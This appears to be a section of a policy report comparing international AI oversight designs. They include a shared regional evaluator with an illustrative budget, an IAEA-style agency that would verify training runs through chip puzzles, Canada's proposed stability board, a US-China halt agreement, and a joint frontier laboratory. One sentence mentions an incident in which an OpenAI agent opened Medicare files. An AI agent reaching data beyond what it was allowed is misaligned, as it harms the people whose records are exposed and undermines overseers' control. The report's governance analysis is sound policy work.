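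### A shared regional evaluator

In one hypothetical design, ten countries in a region would pay for a single evaluator. It would test frontier models before release, repeat the tests in the members' languages and test again when a developer updates a model. It would also compare the incident reports that members receive. Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had given anyone the job of comparing such reports.

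A single contract with each developer would replace ten separate ones. It would specify which version the testers get, for how many days and with which safeguards off. The hardest clause to agree on would be who may read the transcripts, because a developer might trust the evaluator but not all ten governments. As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator could keep the transcripts and send members its findings and the test settings. If an American order made the developer withhold a model, the contract could at least require the developer to tell the evaluator, where the law allows, so that members know the model is untested.

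Most closed models would stay on the developer's servers, and testers would connect remotely. Holding the weights would allow deeper tests but make the evaluator a target for thieves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company had yet reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs. A new public laboratory would struggle to do better, so it should probably begin with remote access and use its own machines for open-weight models.

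Members would also have to decide what a bad result obliges them to do. Suppose the evaluator finds that an agent attacks outside systems in a fifth of its runs. If the finding is only advisory, all ten governments can ignore it. If it triggers an automatic ban, a technical body will have made a decision that parliaments will want to keep for themselves. As a middle course, each member could pass a short law giving its regulator 14 days to restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so. EU countries would have to take part through the Commission, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act.

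### A budget for ten members

The budget below is an illustration, and apart from the price of processors its figures are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 40 people at $250,000 each, including employer's costs | 10.0 |
| Lawyers, security staff and administrators | 12 people at $150,000 each | 1.8 |
| Language reviewers | 10,000 hours at $50 | 0.5 |
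| Secure computing | 256 processors replaced every four years, and as much again for power and protection | 4.0 |
| Use of closed models | Long agent tests on developers' servers | 3.0 |
| Outside specialists | Contracts in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | 4.0 |
| Premises and travel | | 1.7 |
| **Total** | | **25.0** |

The reviewers' hours would cover twelve models a year in ten languages, at about 83 hours per model per language, the same rate as in the small team's test described earlier. The processor price comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which puts 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors at about $500,000. At that price, 256 processors cost $8 million, or $2 million a year over four years.

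Equal shares would be $2.5 million per member, but Britain's budget suggests this may be too low. The British institute spends £66 million a year, which is up to £660,000 per technical employee with all other costs included. Forty people at that rate would cost about $35 million, or $3.5 million per member. Salaries alone could explain the difference, because doubling the technical staff's pay to keep developers from hiring them away would also raise the total to $35 million. Even the higher share is about half of what Canada spends on its own institute.

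Equal shares would be hard on the poorest members. The group could instead split half the cost equally and half in proportion to the size of each economy. A country with 40 percent of the group's output would then pay $6.25 million of the $25 million, and the other nine would pay about $2.1 million each on average. The largest contributor would probably want to choose which models to test first, so the founding agreement should protect testing in the smaller members' languages from cuts.

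### An agency on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Belfield proposes a similar International AI Agency. It would mostly supervise governments, which would supervise the AI companies.

Each government would require developers on its territory to announce large training runs, assess the risks, protect the weights and pass independent tests before release. The agency would agree common standards with its members and monitor whether they kept to them. Later it would try out audits and inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and help members share the benefits of AI.

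Inspectors need a way to find undeclared training runs. Belfield describes one method, in which inspectors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors learn whether the chip is in use without seeing the work it is doing, which protects the company's secrets.

Countries would join to get the most advanced chips, which a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar them from importing unless the agency had certified their rules. Belfield thinks this could work because few companies make what AI needs. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

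That incentive is strong for a country that imports chips and weak for the United States, whose companies design them. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, and he treated it as a step towards the agency. President Trump revoked the order four months later. Chatham House argues that Washington has no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept outsiders examining confidential weights and training methods.

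The early steps are joint tests and a stronger International Network, which middle powers could take on without the United States or China. They could even inspect American-owned data centres on their own soil. An agency confined to its members' territory could show that nobody was hiding a training run in France or the Emirates, but it couldn't enter the sites in the United States and China where developers train most frontier models.

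The method also depends on dangerous models needing enormous amounts of computing. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed that, and DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, already falls well below the usual compute thresholds.

### Canada's technology stability board

In mid-September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a "technology stability board" resembling the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. After talking to his G7 counterparts, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

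The Financial Stability Board does nothing comparable. It monitors the financial system and recommends policies, but leaves inspecting banks to national supervisors. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China, as well as international institutions and groups of regulators. Its secretariat is in Basel, and it consults about 70 more jurisdictions through regional groups, according to the board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026).

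A close copy for AI would therefore have national institutes do the testing, while the board compared their findings and pointed out gaps in members' rules. The board would not need its own right of access, and it could start without Washington or Beijing. But most middle powers would have no supervisor of frontier developers to send to it. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the financial board, made a similar point in August when he told G20 finance ministers that many countries had no protocols for managing the development and release of advanced models (Dayanc, 2026, *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*).

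If the board tested models itself, as Solomon described, it would be closer to the shared evaluator and need the same access. In his reported remarks, Solomon did not say who would make a developer hand over an unreleased model. His talks could in principle settle this, since the G7 includes the United States. But BetaKit reported that experts and policymakers at the Ottawa meeting in June privately feared the US was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

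The idea is older than Carney's proposal. In August 2023, Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to watch for disruption and coordinate the response. The consultancy also proposed a scientific panel and an arms-control arrangement between the United States, China and their largest technology companies. Solomon, then a journalist, hosted a podcast that month about an essay on AI governance by Eurasia Group's founder, Ian Bremmer, and Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the developer Inflection AI (GZERO Media's *GZERO World with Ian Bremmer Podcast* (2023)). The UN now has a scientific panel. The Canadian proposal omits the arms-control arrangement, which Eurasia Group thought necessary to contain the race between the two powers.

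On 3 December 2026 Solomon said that the need for a board had become more urgent and that "we need to set something up very quickly". He wouldn't say whether it was certain to happen, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that would put the United States and China, the two countries Canada's board could operate without, in charge of an Executive Council. The council could later admit other states. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely.

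The rules would be far stricter than any law now in force.

| Training run or group of chips | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

The ban would cover training that uses at least a tenth of the computing that puts a model in the EU's strictest class. It would rule out training another model like DeepSeek-V3, though people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Governments would find hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, and members could punish violators with sanctions or disrupt their projects.

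Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to include everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On this view, middle powers matter mainly because someone might continue development there.

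The authors accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. If it ever did, the agreement would reach the companies and data centres that a middle-power agency couldn't. Other countries would have less say, though a state with particular leverage over AI development, such as the Netherlands through its chipmaking machines, might get a seat on the council. Middle powers could also verify agreements as neutral parties, as Astralis Foundation suggests, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other to do it. A shared evaluator would give them people with some of the necessary skills. The evaluator's own 256 processors would have to move into a monitored facility.

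### The case for a joint laboratory

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, argues for building a model jointly. A summary on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, explains that members would share the large one-time cost of training the model, and each country could then run its own copy without sending its data abroad. The precedents are CERN and Airbus, which let European countries pool their resources and compete with the United States.

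The summary reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count includes, for example, a French researcher at a company in California, whom a joint laboratory would have to persuade to leave her job. The 87 are therefore people the laboratory could try to recruit.

The computing is easier to check. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 processors, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. The time that a training run takes is roughly:

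time = total operations ÷ (processors × operations per second for each)

Assume that each processor manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's advertised speed.

| Training run | Operations | Jupiter | One gigafactory | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 1 day | 5 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025, outside estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 20 months | 5 months | 1 month |
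| Possible run in 2030, cited by Belfield | 2 × 10²⁹ | 660 years | 160 years | 32 years |

The last column is optimistic, because spreading one run over five distant sites would slow it down. All the columns assume that nobody else is using the machines, though newer processors will be faster. Even so, by 2027 Europe could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in a few months. The model would be about two years behind by then, and Europe could not do the 2030 run without far more machines.

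If renting a processor costs $2.50 an hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $870 million. That fits the summary's estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model in 2025. A laboratory also pays for experiments, failed runs and salaries. If the final run makes up a quarter of the total, one model would cost about $3.5 billion, or $350 million for each of ten members. That is 140 times what each would pay for the regional evaluator, and they would have to pay again for the next model.

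Leading developers no longer publish enough to estimate what their 2026 models cost, but their spending points to higher costs. Chatham House cites early estimates that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments this year. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that just four of them planned to spend about $725 billion. The EU has committed a total of more than €20 billion to AI computing, which those four companies would spend in less than two weeks. Chatham House also reports Sam Altman's projection that future training runs will each need $100 billion in capital.

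The summary's best reply is that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the leaders while spending less. A joint laboratory could follow them and concentrate on reliability instead of trying to win every benchmark. In September, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for a small version of this, Bengio's LawZero, to develop AI that is trustworthy from the start. According to The Logic, Bengio thinks it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that middle powers can no longer catch up. Brookings says they can't match the United States or China in every part of the industry and shouldn't try to be self-sufficient. On these figures, a joint laboratory could build a useful model but would need far more money to stay at the frontier.

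### Authority over one model

The members would have unusual control over the one model they built, because they could perform all five functions of oversight. Their evaluators could examine the weights and watch the training, their governments could delay the release or shut the model down, and their own staff would tell them about incidents.

A joint laboratory would give its members no authority over anyone else's models. If ten countries had owned a frontier model in June 2026, OpenAI's agent could still have opened the Medicare files, and Australia would have had no more right to be told. The laboratory might help indirectly by training evaluators and by giving members a substitute if they barred an American model. But the same governments would be both selling and regulating their model, and ministers who had spent $3.5 billion on it might be reluctant to find it unsafe.

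Another objection is that a new developer would intensify the race. Companies often say they can't slow down because a rival would overtake them, and a well-funded public laboratory would be one more rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have perhaps two years before anyone else caught up. A successful joint laboratory would shorten that time.

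Some in the middle powers, however, distrust calls for restraint. CityNews reports that France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said those now leading want to slow everyone else down "so they can stay in first place". A joint laboratory could partly answer both worries if its founding treaty committed it to stop whenever the leading developers verifiably stopped. Without such a clause, the objection seems strong, because governments that had paid for the laboratory would expect it to keep up.

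Belfield instead proposes a US-led partnership in which allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs together. Existing projects would eventually join it, reducing the number of competitors. He argues that it would be more legitimate and secure than projects run by a single company or state. It would also leave the allies dependent on Washington, which the joint laboratory is meant to avoid. Scher and colleagues reject joint development for now, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

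### Waiting for a crisis

Many of these designs need more agreement than governments have shown. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) set out Chatham House's argument that this may change only after a crisis. They point to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the creation of the Financial Stability Board. Governments also strengthened their cyber authorities after the 2017 WannaCry attacks, in which malicious software locked computers around the world.

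The examples are good evidence that a crisis can speed up an agreement, but poor evidence that an agreement requires one. States founded the IAEA in 1957, long before Chernobyl. Because it existed, they could adopt a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after the explosion. Wilkinson and colleagues draw much the same lesson and advise governments to prepare by drafting treaties that states can adopt quickly, agreeing on red lines, and giving safety institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency.

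Governments would also need to agree on what counts as an emergency. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that thresholds can identify the incidents that need a joint response. Without thresholds, governments have to argue over whether each new incident is an emergency. Solomon's remarks in December came days after an attack on Canadian government systems in which, officials said, the attackers had used AI. It affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents. On the day of his remarks, Solomon announced $2 million for cybersecurity research at Canada's institute, but the stability board was still under discussion.

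It is sensible to prepare for a crisis but dangerous to rely on one, because the first large accident may harm a country with few means to respond. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, there might also be no chance to learn from the accident.

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before any international agreement. Incident reporting is the clearest case, since a parliament can require developers to report what their agents do without waiting for the United States, China or its neighbours. This argument is compatible with that of Wilkinson and colleagues, who find that crisis responses work best when monitoring is already in place. A stability board founded quickly after a disaster would have little to monitor if its members had not already collected reports.

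### What each design requires

The costs and times below are rough estimates, apart from Belfield's view of how long an agency would take.

| | Shared regional evaluator | Technology stability board | Agency on the IAEA model | Joint frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $25–35 million a year | A small secretariat, or as much as the evaluator if it tests models itself | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year once it inspects data centres | About $3.5 billion for a model on the scale of 2025, and more for later ones |
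| People | 40 technical staff and reviewers in ten languages | Officials from national regulators and institutes | Inspectors and chip specialists | Hundreds of leading researchers and engineers |
| Law | An agreement among members and a short law in each | None to start; national laws to carry out its advice | A treaty, national rules for developers and controls on chip exports | A treaty on funding, control and release |
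| Access | Contracts with developers | Through national institutes; unsettled for tests of its own | Governments admit inspectors | Complete for its own model, none to rivals' |
| Consent of the great powers | In practice, American consent for unreleased American models | Not needed for advice; American consent for tests before release | Both, if it is to inspect the main training sites | Not needed in law, but the US could restrict chips |
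| Time | One to two years | Under a year to found | Years or decades | Three years or more |
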